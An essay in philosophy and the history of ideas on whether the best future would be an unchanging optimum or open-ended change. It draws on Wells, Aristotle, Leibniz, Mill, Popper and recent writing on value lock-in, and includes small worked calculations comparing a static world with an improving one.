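# Static perfection or open-ended change: what makes a future good

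## What the dispute is about

Philosophers, theologians and writers of utopias disagree about whether the best possible future would ever need to change. Some think the world could reach a state that could not be improved, and that a civilisation that reached it would have every reason to stay there. Others think a future without discovery, novelty or growth would be missing something, however happy its people were. The disagreement appears in political thought, in religious accounts of heaven and, more recently, in writing on the very long-term future, where some authors think that people alive now could determine what the world is like for a very long time.

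Imagine two worlds. In one, people work out what the best condition is, reach it, and hold it. Ten thousand years later, the music is as good as it was at the start, friendships are as close, no one is ill, and no one wishes anything were different. Everything that happens has, in its essentials, happened many times before. In the other world, every century brings arts, sciences and ways of living that people a century earlier could not have described. Life is good, but it always has faults that a later age will fix, and sometimes a change turns out to be a serious mistake.

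People who prefer the unchanging world object that every generation in the changing one lives below a level people could have reached, and keeps risking what it has. Those who prefer the changing world object that people in the unchanging one, though they live pleasantly, can't discover anything new or add to what their ancestors left them.

One ideal is a *static optimum*, a state of the world that is as good as possible and does not change. The other is *open-ended change*, which has no final state and keeps producing new things rather than mere rearrangements of old ones.

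### Wells's two kinds of utopia

The English novelist H. G. Wells (1905) drew this contrast in *A Modern Utopia*, which is half treatise and half story. Earlier utopias, he wrote, were "perfect and static States", in which one happy generation followed another exactly like it. A modern utopia "must be not static but kinetic", a stage that leads to better ones. Wells attributed the difference to Darwin. Earlier utopian writers had mostly ignored competition among differing individuals, which Wells considered the substance of life. His utopia would make that competition more humane, but people would still succeed or fail.

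Later in the book, Wells uses "kinetic" in nearly the opposite sense, as part of a rough classification of minds. "Poietic" people have imaginations that go beyond what anyone already knows, while "Kinetic" people are able and often more trustworthy but have no wish to do anything new. In his account, states on Earth rise through Poietic people and then come under the control of Kinetic ones. The Kinetic people run things efficiently, but growth stops in one department after another, and when outside conditions change, the state can no longer adapt and meets revolution or defeat. The founders of his utopia therefore wanted a world government that would be "rapidly progressive and adaptable, and yet coherent, persistent, powerful, and efficient". They relied largely on money and free time to achieve this. Everyone gets a good education that leaves some hours free, and a minimum wage protects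 that leisure through adult life. Laboratories stand beside every municipal power station, and a worldwide research foundation supports more than a million people.

Wells's two types work better as ideals that a person might hold than as a description of utopian writing. The political scientist Lyman Tower Sargent (2006), in *In Defense of Utopia*, objects that "perfect" means finished and unchanging, and that very few utopias fit the word. Thomas More did not present his island as perfect, and Edward Bellamy wrote a sequel to *Looking Backward* in which his good society had changed. The only exceptions Sargent can think of are certain myths of an earthly paradise and some pictures of heaven that were popular in the late nineteenth century. He compares the ordinary utopia to a photograph, which captures one moment of something with a past and a future. He grants that most utopias contain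 safeguards against radical change, but argues that people who have finally got something to work would naturally want them. By contrast, Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, cites Krishan Kumar's definition of utopia as a state of "impossible perfection".

A world can change over time and still be uniform. Wells's utopians share one state and one language, and when the language develops, it develops everywhere at once. In a passage that Sargent quotes, Isaiah Berlin grouped Wells with Plato as a believer in a single way of life for all mankind. Berlin objected to sameness between people, so change over time would not meet his objection.

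### Three reasons for wanting change

People who favor the changing world do so for quite different reasons, which are easy to confuse. Separating them requires the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, Zimmerman and Bradley's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that *intrinsic value* is the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". All other value is extrinsic, and the most familiar sort is *instrumental value*, which a thing has because of what it leads to. Bitter medicine has instrumental value because it brings relief, which most people would say is good in itself. A common test for intrinsic value is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone, with no consequences, and ask whether its existence would still be good.

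With that in hand, three claims come apart:

- Change is useful. A society that can change can correct its mistakes, and can adapt when its surroundings alter.
- People need change. Human beings get bored, and a life without anything fresh goes badly for the one who lives it.
- Change or variety is good in itself, whatever it leads to and whether or not anyone craves it.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, makes a current version of the argument from usefulness. It argues that every generation has been confident it knew what a perfect society looked like, and its descendants have found the picture obviously wrong. People today should expect the same of their own designs. The essay also criticises Karl Popper's policy of simply fixing the most urgent problems one by one, because that gives no way to choose among many large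 problems arriving together. It proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a waystation from which society can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. This is a strong reason not to stop changing early, but a society might still use the waystation to find a final state and then settle there.

Claims about what people need depend on facts about minds, so the argument from boredom would not apply to a creature that never tired of its pleasures. Even for human beings, the argument shows only that a person needs variety within a life, which a world that never changes as a whole may provide. Someone with eighty years to live and a very large library will not run out of books, even if no one ever adds another. The same caution applies to the need for something worth doing, which becomes pressing in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "solved world", one so advanced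 and well governed that human effort is no longer needed.

Suppose the world is perfect, everyone knows it is, everyone enjoys it fully without ever tiring of it, and nothing outside can disturb it. Nobody then needs change to correct mistakes, adapt to new conditions or relieve boredom. If such a world still loses something by staying the same, that can only be because change or variety is good in itself.

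A critic may fairly object that calling an unchanging world perfect assumes that change is not good in itself. The example can instead stipulate only that each moment is as good as any moment can be. The two sides then disagree about whether a history made up entirely of such moments is the best possible history. Anyone who assumes *additive value*, meaning that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, will say that it is, at least compared with any other history of the same length and size. Someone who thinks change is good in itself has to say that the order of the moments, or the differences between them, adds value beyond that sum.

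The restated example also assumes that there is a best kind of moment. Perhaps there is none, and a better condition is always possible. A static optimum would then be impossible, and a civilisation would have a reason to keep improving even if the process of improvement had no value in itself.

Variety is also different from change. *Variety* is difference among things that exist, and those things can all exist at the same time. A world of ten thousand different cultures that never change would have enormous variety. *Novelty* is being unlike what came before, so it requires time. Something can be new to one person, as when a child first hears a fugue, or to the whole world, as when somebody wrote the first one. A person could value the ten thousand cultures highly and see no need for a new one.

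People who praise variety often praise it for its usefulness. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), pictured a utopia made of many communities that people freely join and leave. He based it on a thought experiment in which people create worlds by imagining them. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and believe would be stable. Because people want different things, there will be many stable worlds. As Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*, diversity matters here only as far as preferences differ, and not for its own sake. If everyone turned out to want the same institutions, a single homogeneous community would be better.

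Wells used all three kinds of reason without distinguishing them. He jokes that the old utopias would go on "until the Gods grew weary", which hints at boredom, though in the gods watching rather than the inhabitants. His remark that each stronger light shows up fresh obscurities below is about error, because it implies that nobody should build for ever on present knowledge. His theory of how states decay is also about error. But he also credits his utopian philosophers with finding "the ultimate significance in life in individuality, novelty and the undefined", a view that gives these things value far beyond their usefulness. He asserts this view more than he argues for it. A reader could accept everything he says about error and decay and still think that a society that had escaped both should stay as it was.

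Even if someone established that change has intrinsic worth, that would not settle how anyone should act. Sand retells an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A man on a train leans out of the window in a tunnel and sprays paint on the wall. He says that it will look beautiful, and invites the passenger opposite to help. The passenger may agree that it will be beautiful, and even that the beauty is good in itself, but has little inclination to help because no one will ever see it. Sand concludes that intrinsic value often fails to motivate people. The beauty may still have worth, but the example suggests that someone could grant novelty some intrinsic worth and still give it very little weight beside health, safety or happiness.

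### What exactly stands still

"Static" can mean several things, because a future can be still at one level and change at another. The smallest level is a single moment's experience, such as an unbroken feeling of calm. The next is a life, which may repeat the same days or develop. Above that is a society's whole way of living, including its arts, work, beliefs and customs. The fourth level is the rules under which the society changes, such as a constitution or a settled procedure for deciding what to do next.

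Chess shows how far apart these can be. The queen and bishop have moved as they do now since about the end of the fifteenth century, and a player of that time could sit down today after learning a few later adjustments. The games are another matter. Within rules that hardly move, opening theory has been overturned again and again, styles of play have come and gone, and a single player may spend forty years getting better. Anyone who called chess static because of its rulebook would be wrong about nearly everything that chess players care about. (Whether the games amount to open-ended change is less clear, since a sceptic could call every one of them a rearrangement of the same thirty-two pieces.)

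A society can also stay the same while the lives in it change. The happy, identical generations that Wells disliked make up a static society, but each child in it still learns to read, falls in love for the first time and grows old, and all of it is new to that child. Conversely, a person who lived for ever could repeat the same contented day without end while the society outside changed beyond recognition. A strictly unchanging experience would rule out even listening to a tune. So an argument that a frozen *moment* would be a poor thing to be stuck in, or that an endlessly repeated *life* would be tedious, does not yet count against an unchanging society.

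In Nozick's utopia, the framework that lets people found, join and leave communities stays in place while the communities come and go. Traditional utopian theory, as Bader describes it, expected no change in a utopia, because any departure from the best world would make things worse or at most leave them equal. Nozick agrees that nothing in a utopia could be improved, but he defines "best" relative to what the inhabitants want, so the best arrangement changes when their preferences do. His framework permits change but doesn't require it, since nothing would need to change if preferences stayed the same.

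Wells allows even the rules to change. The samurai, the voluntary order that governs his world, live under a strict Rule, but it is revised every year, as is their book of approved writings. The minimum age for joining was at first twenty-five for everyone and was later lowered to twenty-one for women. But the world state itself is supposed to last, so not everything can change.

A world state of that kind is close to a *singleton*, Bostrom's (2005) term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a moral code, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A singleton must keep its own position fixed, but the definition doesn't require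 the world under it to be grey and uniform, as critics tend to picture it. Bostrom notes that a singleton might contain a great variety of independent people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and might even promote diversity on purpose.

*Lock-in* means fixing values, institutions or an outcome so firmly that they last indefinitely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) describes value lock-in as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. A singleton, meaning a single power that rules the world, does not by itself cause this, because a world republic could keep changing its values. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, cites one by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which the values of a single artificial intelligence that rules the world are locked in if they stay the same over time.

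Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that a society might lock itself into a narrow range of paths that still involve constant change, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. It therefore favours a looser definition, which Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, that counts a feature of the world as locked in once the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has shrunk greatly, even if it is still changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its form of government might change greatly over the following centuries, but the long-run future might still depend on which country had become dominant.

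People can also choose to make a process permanent rather than a particular result. According to a summary of a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the philosopher William MacAskill offers the American Constitutional Convention as a model for locking in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiment. Such a world would have permanent rules, but its way of life could still change. It would become a static optimum only if the deliberation reached an answer that nobody afterwards found reason to revise.

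## Whether a perfect state lacks anything by not improving

Suppose people found an answer that nobody had reason to revise, put it into practice and then changed nothing more. Several ancient philosophers thought that a being in the best condition has no reason to leave it. Their opponents think that improvement is itself part of what is good, so a world that has reached its peak lacks something. A simple formula for testing this second view supports it less than one might expect.

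### Why a perfect being would stay as it is

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a god would ever change shape, as gods often do in Greek poetry. He argues that nothing outside could force a god to change, because the better a thing is, the less outside forces can alter it. He says a god would not choose to change either, because a perfect being lacks neither virtue nor beauty and so "can only change for the worse", and nobody willingly makes himself worse.

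Plato argued that a god, being perfect, could change only for the worse. The same reasoning could apply to a perfect society, but it holds only if there is a single best condition. If several conditions are equally good and none is better, a perfect society could move among them without getting worse.

At the end of Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks why people want change. He thinks that no single thing always pleases us, because human nature has more than one element and what suits one goes against another. A being with a simple nature would always find the same activity most pleasant, which is why "God always enjoys a single and simple pleasure". A poet had written that change in all things is sweet. Aristotle replies that it is sweet to us because of a defect, since a nature that needs change is neither simple nor good.

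Aristotle could attribute an "activity of immobility" to such a god without contradiction, because he thought that some activities are complete at every moment. Someone who looks at the sea for a second has seen it, and looking for another second doesn't finish anything. He thought pleasure was complete in the same way. Building a temple, by contrast, is unfinished until the end, since each stage is for the sake of a later one. If the best things in life are more like seeing than like building, a world that stopped progressing would not be leaving something unfinished.

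It is doubtful how much of this applies to human beings. Aristotle himself says that our nature is not simple, so a single unvarying pleasure would suit God but not us. Someone who admires versatility could also disagree with him about which creature is defective, and say it is the one that can enjoy only one thing.

Epicurus thought that people could reach the limit too. In a passage reprinted by Lapham's Quarterly, he names bodily health and an untroubled mind as the goals of a happy life, and says that anyone free from pain and fear doesn't need to look for anything missing. In his maxims, he adds that bodily pleasure stops growing once the pain of want is gone, and after that only varies. He also holds that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time, if we measure pleasure by reason. On this view, new pleasures wouldn't improve the life of someone who had reached the limit.

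Welfare could come in degrees and still have a maximum, though one might object that anything that comes in degrees can always be increased. Aristotle answered a similar argument in the tenth book of the *Ethics* (*Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good* in the same edition). Some philosophers had argued that pleasure is indeterminate because there can be more or less of it, and he replied that health also admits of degrees without being indeterminate. But Epicurus sets the maximum very low. If someone who has no pain or fear hears music for the first time, he has to say that her life has only become different, although most people would say that it has got better.

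### Mill's stationary state

Economists before the mid-nineteenth century expected capital and population to stop growing one day, and they dreaded this "stationary state". Adam Smith assumed that most people would be "pinched and stinted" in a country whose wealth had stopped growing. J. R. M'Culloch went further and used "prosperity" to mean the rapid increase of wealth.

John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought that the stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". He disliked the view that "trampling, crushing, elbowing" is the natural lot of human beings. In the best state, he wrote, nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears being pushed back by others trying to get ahead. He pictured well-paid workers, a limit on what anyone could inherit, and far more people with the leisure to enjoy "the graces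 of life". He also wanted to preserve solitude and wild nature, and hoped the population would stop growing long before people had to plough up all the flowering wild land to feed themselves.

Only capital and population stop growing in Mill's stationary state, so he was not defending a static optimum. He expected "as much scope as ever for all kinds of mental culture", and thought people more likely to improve the art of living once they had stopped worrying about getting ahead. He also expected invention to continue, though it would shorten the working day instead of adding to wealth. He even preferred the struggle for riches to letting people's energies "rust and stagnate", at least until they had learned to want something better. Mill gives good reasons for thinking that a society can do without growth in capital and population, but he never suggests that it could do without growth altogether.

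### Hobbes and the next desire

In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denies that there is any final condition to reach, and he rejects the "greatest good" of the old moral philosophers. He describes happiness in this life as a continual progress of desire from one object to another, in which getting one thing is only the way to the next, rather than "the repose of a mind satisfied". He thinks a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses and imagination had stopped.

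This contradicts Epicurus, but it is a weaker objection to an unchanging society than it seems. Hobbes describes people moving from one desire to the next, and he never claims that each new object is better than the last. His kings, for example, secure their power and then want fame, or ease, or admiration for some skill. People in a society that stayed the same for ten thousand years could still want dinner, then conversation, then sleep.

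Much of the restlessness also comes from insecurity. Hobbes writes of a "restless desire of power after power", but explains that people don't always seek more power in the hope of greater delight. Sometimes they seek it because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. A world that reliably protected everyone's means of living well would remove that motive. His remaining claim is that to live is to want things. If he is right, Aristotle's God is a poor model for human beings.

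### Leibniz's three curves

In a letter to Louis Bourguet in August 1715, the German philosopher and mathematician G. W. Leibniz drew the possibilities as shapes, with time along the base and the perfection of the world at each moment as the height. The letter appears in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, an English selection of his papers.

- The rectangle is a world that is always equally perfect. Leibniz thought that such a world probably had no beginning.
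- The triangle is a world that had a beginning and has been improving ever since.
- The hyperbola is a world that had no beginning and has been improving from all eternity.

According to Strickland's *Leibniz on Whether the World Increases in Perfection*, a created thing is more perfect the more power, knowledge and goodness it has, and the world's perfection at a moment is the sum of the perfection of everything in it. Leibniz held that the number of created things never changes, so the world can improve only if those things improve on balance.

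Leibniz told Bourguet that he saw no way to prove which shape was right. But he added that even if the world always improves, so that no moment is absolutely perfect, the whole sequence can still be the best one possible. Anyone who values improvement for its own sake needs this idea, because it allows the best history to contain no best moment. However, Leibniz brings in the rising curves on the supposition that the world could not have received all its perfection at once, and he gives no reason in the letter for holding perfection back if it was available from the start.

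Even in Leibniz's rectangle, where the world's perfection stays constant, the world can change. Strickland reports that in the *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz responded to the suggestion that the best possible world would be eternal and unchangeable. He replied that the best may turn into something else that is neither better nor worse. A person who goes from enjoying music to enjoying painting may enjoy both equally, and gain only novelty. Plato's argument does not rule out this kind of change. In 1716 Leibniz gave Bourguet a reason for it: two equally perfect states together contain more kinds of perfection than one of them alone. This is an argument for variety over time, and it doesn't require the world to improve.

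Leibniz changed his mind about whether the world's perfection increases or stays constant. In a note from about 1689 or 1690, he wrote that the world continuously becomes more perfect, and that staying in one state, "no matter how excellent", would bring him torpor and not pleasure. In a paper from the mid-1690s, he leaned towards constant perfection for the world, while also writing that supreme happiness consists in "the continuous increase of joy". He saw that both can be true only if some creatures decline as others rise. Strickland, who does not discuss the earlier note, concludes that Leibniz favoured constant perfection for part of his career and was undecided by about 1710. Strickland suspects that the afterlife was the reason for this indecision. Leibniz expected the saved to improve without end and the damned to sink only so far, and he could not work out how the gains and losses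 compared.

Leibniz's remark about torpor is his most direct objection to a static optimum. Like the argument from boredom, it is limited because some creatures might never feel torpor.

### Lives that rise and lives that fall

The late nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that a process that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad, even if both contain the same total of good. He called this the *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone feels torpor.

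He based this preference on a kind of moral perception. Dewalque (2019), in *Brentano's Case for Optimism*, explains that for Brentano a thing is good in itself if it is the object of "correct love", an attraction that the person experiences, at the same time, as the only fitting attitude to take. Brentano also held that it is wrong to consider something's value in isolation, so he could say that an ordinary day is worth more in a history when it follows a bad day than when it follows a splendid one. He offers little more to someone who doesn't find the preference self-evident.

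The American philosopher J. David Velleman gave the idea its best-known example in 1991. One life begins in deprivation, goes through a troubled youth and many setbacks, and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. Another begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in misery. Even if the good and bad moments add up to the same amount in each, most people think the first life is better.

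Velleman compares a rising life with a declining one, so a preference for the rising life doesn't show that a level life would be worse. People may prefer the rising life because they value improvement, or only because they dread decline, and a level life has no decline in it. A fairer test would compare a life that stays at five out of ten with one that climbs steadily from zero to ten, and it is much less obvious which of those is better. It is also hard to imagine the totals as equal. Someone whose life is improving usually looks forward to more, and someone whose life is getting worse has regrets, and these feelings belong in the totals too.

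Even if Brentano was right, his comparison doesn't apply to the static optimum. A world that is always at the highest possible level has more total welfare than any world that rises to that level over the same period. Anyone who prefers the rising world has to think that improvement is worth some loss of welfare.

### What a bonus for improvement can buy

Suppose the static world always has welfare 1, the highest possible level. The rising world has welfare u(t), which starts at 0 and approaches 1, with t in centuries. At each moment the rising world also gets a bonus of k times the rate at which its welfare is rising, or a penalty of the same size if its welfare falls at that rate. The number k measures how much one cares about improvement, because a rise from 0 to 1 is worth as much as k centuries at welfare 1.

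Adding up k times the rate of rise gives k times the total rise. By time T the bonus therefore comes to

k × (u(T) − u(0)),

and it can never be more than k, however long the world lasts. The price of the bonus is the shortfall, which is the welfare the rising world has missed by being below 1. Both worlds pile up unlimited welfare if they last for ever, so the thing to compare is their running totals at the same date. The rising world is ahead when its bonus is larger than its shortfall.

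If improvement is slow, with u(t) = 1 − 1/(1 + t), the total shortfall by time T is ln(1 + T), which grows without limit. If improvement is much faster, with u(t) = 1 − e^(−t), the total shortfall never exceeds 1.

| Centuries | Welfare, slow rise | Shortfall so far, slow rise | Welfare, fast rise | Shortfall so far, fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
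| 99 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the slow rise, the static world wins in the end whatever k is, but this can take a long time because logarithms grow so slowly. The static world takes the lead after about 14,000 years if k is 5, and after about 2.2 million if k is 10. With the fast rise, the bonus at every date is exactly k times the shortfall, so if k is above 1, the rising world is ahead from the start and stays ahead.

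This result is awkward for people who favor open-ended change, because the world that always has noticeable improvements left to make does worse than the static one. The rising world that beats the static one makes nearly all its improvements early and then hardly changes. After ten centuries, it is within one part in 20,000 of the ceiling.

Those who favor open-ended change could reply that welfare has no ceiling, so no static state is the best possible. A world whose welfare rises past every level will overtake one that stays at 1, even if improvement adds no value of its own. Leibniz wrote that if every perfection can be increased, the perfection of the universe must always be increasing.

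Another reply is to change the bonus to k times the square root of the rate of rise. On the slow curve the rate is 1/(1 + t)², and its square root is 1/(1 + t), which is exactly the shortfall at that moment. The slowly rising world is now better than the perfect static one whenever k is above 1. But under this formula, a rise of a given size gets a larger total bonus the longer it takes, so even a tiny improvement could get an enormous bonus if people spread it over enough time.

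### Starting low on purpose

If improvement is worth that much, people could have a reason to make the beginning worse, just as a parent could have a reason to starve a small child so that its life would improve later. Suppose k is 2 and the founders of a new world can choose its starting level of welfare, which will then climb to 1 along the fast curve. If they start at 1, welfare doesn't rise and there is no bonus. If they start at 0, they lose 1 and gain 2. If they start at −10, with everyone in agony, they lose 11 and gain 22. The result scores higher under the formula the lower they start.

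The penalty for falling does at least prevent people from wrecking a good world just to rebuild it. Without the penalty, a civilisation could collect the bonus repeatedly by collapsing and recovering.

Leibniz's proviso offers one way to avoid this problem. If improvement matters only where nobody can have perfection at once, nobody will ever be in a position to choose a low start over a perfect one. But accepting this means conceding that a world that could be perfect immediately would lack nothing by being so. Leibniz took the opposite view in the note of 1689 or 1690, where he wrote that God did not have to achieve the greatest things immediately, because there would then have been no more change. That amounts to accepting the low start, at least for the universe as a whole.

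One could also treat improvement as a tie-breaker that matters only when totals are equal, which is all that Brentano's example supports. Nobody would then give up any welfare for improvement, and it would never count against a static optimum, which has a higher total than the improving alternatives.

Velleman would say that the formula measures the wrong thing. He compares two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed by happiness. One stays, and the marriage becomes happy because of what the couple learned from their trouble. The other gets divorced, regards the ten years as a loss and is happy with someone else. Welfare rises equally in both lives, but he thinks the first is better, because the bad years turned out to be good for something. On this view a steeper rise in welfare adds nothing by itself, so there is no reason to starve the child. But people in an unchanging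 society could also learn from their bad years, by quarrelling and making up, or by failing at the violin before getting it right.

In a rising life, the person who has the hard childhood also enjoys the happy old age, but in a rising history the early generations bear the hardship and later ones get the benefit. Someone could therefore hold that a rising history is better as a whole and still say that it would be wrong to impose a bad beginning on anyone. That deals with the founders who start low on purpose, but not with bad beginnings that nobody chose. Those would still count as good luck if k were high enough, and it is hard to think of the child mortality of the ancient world in that way.

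## Two arguments against a final ideal: error and conflict among goods

Even if improvement has no value in itself, people may not know which state of the world is best, and a society that stops changing may settle in a worse one. The philosopher Karl Popper used this worry to argue against planning a perfect society. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin went further and held that even people who made no mistakes could not describe a perfect society, because some good things exclude others.

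### Popper's case against blueprints

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper published mostly on science and acknowledged that nature interested him more than politics. He treated political plans much like scientific theories, as guesses that people should expect to correct.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper read Plato as wanting to end the correction of errors. On this reading, Plato thought all social change was decay from an original pattern, and designed the city of the *Republic* to halt it with fixed classes, controlled education and censorship of the poets. Popper thought such a city appeals to people because freedom is a strain. In a "closed" or tribal society, custom answers most questions about how to live, while in an "open" one people have to answer for themselves, among strangers and without certainty. *The Open Society*,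 a later commentary that shares its title with Popper's book, explains that in his view many people cannot bear this, and that some of the greatest Western thinkers have urged a return to something like the closed society under the name of utopia.

That explains why people might want a static society, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to want one. In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argues that they would be. He examines a line of reasoning that many people accept without noticing where it leads. On this view, an action is rational only in relation to some end, so a government that wants to act rationally must first decide on its final end and describe the ideal state and the route to it. Popper calls this utopianism and thinks it leads to tyranny.

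Popper thinks that science can't choose between ultimate ends, just as a scientist can't use physics to decide whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. Some people love violence and would find life without it shallow. Others may be able to persuade them, if they will listen, but can't prove them wrong. Utopians who disagree about the ideal society are therefore in much the same position as rival religions. Since a utopian plan needs a single goal, each group has to win the others over or crush them.

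This problem is worse because an ideal society takes a long time to build, and building it changes how people live and therefore what they want. If the goal changes halfway, earlier sacrifices may turn out to have led away from the new one. The planners can keep the goal fixed only by spreading propaganda, suppressing criticism and removing all opposition.

Popper takes the last step in *The Open Society*. He argues that a ruler who discourages criticism, however kind he is, will not hear complaints about what he has done, so he can't tell whether his measures are working. Popper also thought that rebuilding a whole society at once makes mistakes hard to trace, because so many things change together that nobody can tell which change did the damage.

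Popper's argument is weakest in its claim about ultimate ends. If reason could not settle them at all, it would be hard to say what it means for the planners to have picked the wrong ideal. Popper doesn't go that far. He says that argument can help people decide on aims, and he offers his own case against blueprints as an argument of that sort. But then a long enough discussion might bring people to agree, and no one would need to crush their opponents.

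The argument is also about how a society reaches its ideal, not about the ideal itself. Popper says he doesn't think political ideals are impossible to realise, and he points out that people once declared it impossible to keep the peace within a state without tyranny. His objections would not apply to a world that reached its best condition by persuasion and luck, with its critics free to speak throughout.

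One of his complaints applies even to people who want endless improvement. He objects that utopians would sacrifice each generation for the next. If people reached a static optimum, somebody would at least enjoy what earlier generations were sacrificed for.

Some scholars of utopia think that Popper and his allies blamed the wrong thing for the disasters of the twentieth century. In *Picture Imperfect*, Jacoby denies that Nazism belongs to the utopian tradition, because its preoccupation with race, war and nation has nothing in common with classical utopian themes. He contrasts it with L. Frank Baum's Land of Oz, which has no money and where everyone works half the time and plays the other half. Sargent concedes more, counting communism, fascism and the free market as utopias that turned into their opposites. But he shows that a passage in which the historian Jacob Talmon blames utopian faith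 in reason works just as well with "faith and tradition" in place of "reason". He concludes that the harm comes from insisting that one utopia is the only correct way of living. Few utopian writers need to insist on this, since few claimed that their societies were perfect. Sargent also thinks that people need utopias to get out of bad ones, as when indigenous peoples set their own vision of a good society against the one that colonists forced on them. Popper could accept most of this, since his argument was always about someone who has settled on a single goal and refuses to give it up.

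### Societies that stand still without a planner

A society can also stay the same without anyone planning it. The physicist David Deutsch, who took much of his philosophy from Popper, calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. He explains this by how ideas spread. *Memes (Deutsch)*, a set of notes on his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), describes two kinds of idea. People adopt "rational" ideas because they have examined them and found them good. "Anti-rational" ideas survive by disabling people's ability to criticise them, through taboo, fear or "because I say so". Where anti-rational ideas dominate, parents teach children not to question what the parents were taught not to question, so very little changes.

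Deutsch connects this with a society's expectations about change. According to a passage of his in the blog post *the beginning of infinity optimism* (2017), a pessimistic civilisation thinks it immoral to behave in untested ways, while an optimistic one is open to suggestions and tolerates dissent. The historian Kevin Jon Fernlund is more sympathetic to the pessimists. The P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies* reproduces a page where he notes that their conservatism wasn't irrational, because without science they couldn't test whether a new idea was true or useful.

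Deutsch gives a good reason to be suspicious of any society whose ideas never change. But his account fits a society that stays the same because people can't criticise it, rather than one where everyone is free to criticise and, after looking hard, nobody finds anything to change. Deutsch would deny that the second kind of society could last, since he thinks that problems are inevitable and that solving one always leads to others. If he is right, a static optimum is impossible, but that doesn't show it would be bad to live in.

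### What it costs to settle too early

A small calculation shows how far the worry about error reaches. Suppose that the right ideal is worth 100 to a civilisation and a wrong one is worth 20. The civilisation has a favourite, and the chance that its favourite is right is 60%. If it fixes that ideal now, for good, the result is worth on average

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

It could instead stay revisable, which means keeping rival views alive and putting up with delay and quarrels. Suppose that this costs 10, and that the civilisation then finds the right ideal 90% of the time. The result is worth

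0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 10 = 82.

So it should wait. Fixing the ideal now would be better only if the chance of being right were already above 77.5%. This break-even chance is the chance of being right after waiting, minus the value lost by waiting divided by the difference in value between a right ideal and a wrong one, or 0.9 − 10/80. If a wrong ideal were catastrophic, making that difference 800, the break-even chance would rise to almost 89%.

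Fernlund's point also fits this calculation. In a society with no good way to test ideas, waiting might lead to the right ideal only 65% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 62, less than the 68 it could get by keeping what it has.

The success rate should depend on where the civilisation starts, since one that was 95% likely to be right would fall to 90% only if its thinking introduced more errors than it corrected. Going from 60% to 90% means catching three-quarters of the possible errors. The table assumes that waiting always catches that share, and that nobody ever argues the civilisation out of an ideal that was right.

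| Chance that the favourite is right | Fix it now | Stay revisable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68 | 82 |
| 70% | 76 | 84 |
| 83.3% | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| 95% | 96 | 89 |
| 100% | 100 | 90 |

There is still a break-even chance, now slightly higher at 83.3%. At the bottom of the table, the civilisation gives up 10 and gains nothing. So the argument from error depends on ignorance, and it weakens as people learn more. It gives them a reason to put off a final decision unless they become sure enough.

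The chances in the table must be the actual chances that an ideal is right, not how confident people feel. If people who feel 95% sure of their ideal turn out to be right half the time, fixing it is worth 60, not 96. Popper's account of suppression suggests how planners could become far too confident, because once their critics are gone, everyone they listen to agrees with them.

Popper might reply that nobody will ever be entitled to enough confidence to make a permanent choice. It is hard to believe that this holds for every choice. People wiped out smallpox as a disease without waiting for a complete theory of the good society, and hardly anyone thinks they should have let it continue in one country in case they changed their minds. (Two laboratories still keep samples of the virus, so people kept an easy way to reverse even that choice.) Popper's claim is much more plausible for a whole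 way of life, which involves thousands of choices that depend on one another.

### Piecemeal reform or a waystation

Popper advised fighting "concrete evils" instead of working for abstract goods. He thought a government should guarantee a minimum income, build hospitals and teach people to read, but leave happiness to private effort. He believed people can agree about evils much more easily than about ideals, because many of them suffer the evils every day and can describe them to the rest, whereas they know ideals only from their own dreams and "the dreams of our poets and prophets". He added that no generation should suffer for a happiness that may never arrive.

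MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on viatopia, thinks this approach can't deal with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every domain. People would have to decide whether to speed it up, to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down, to allow time for security and wisdom. Popper says to fight the most urgent evil first, but a cancer patient and someone who fears a catastrophe will disagree about which evil that is.

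MacAskill compares a society choosing a waystation to a teenager who can get an education without having a career in mind, or to lost hikers who climb to where they can see. The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things a rational person wants whatever else she wants, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's suggested equivalents for a whole society are material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also add institutions that keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time.

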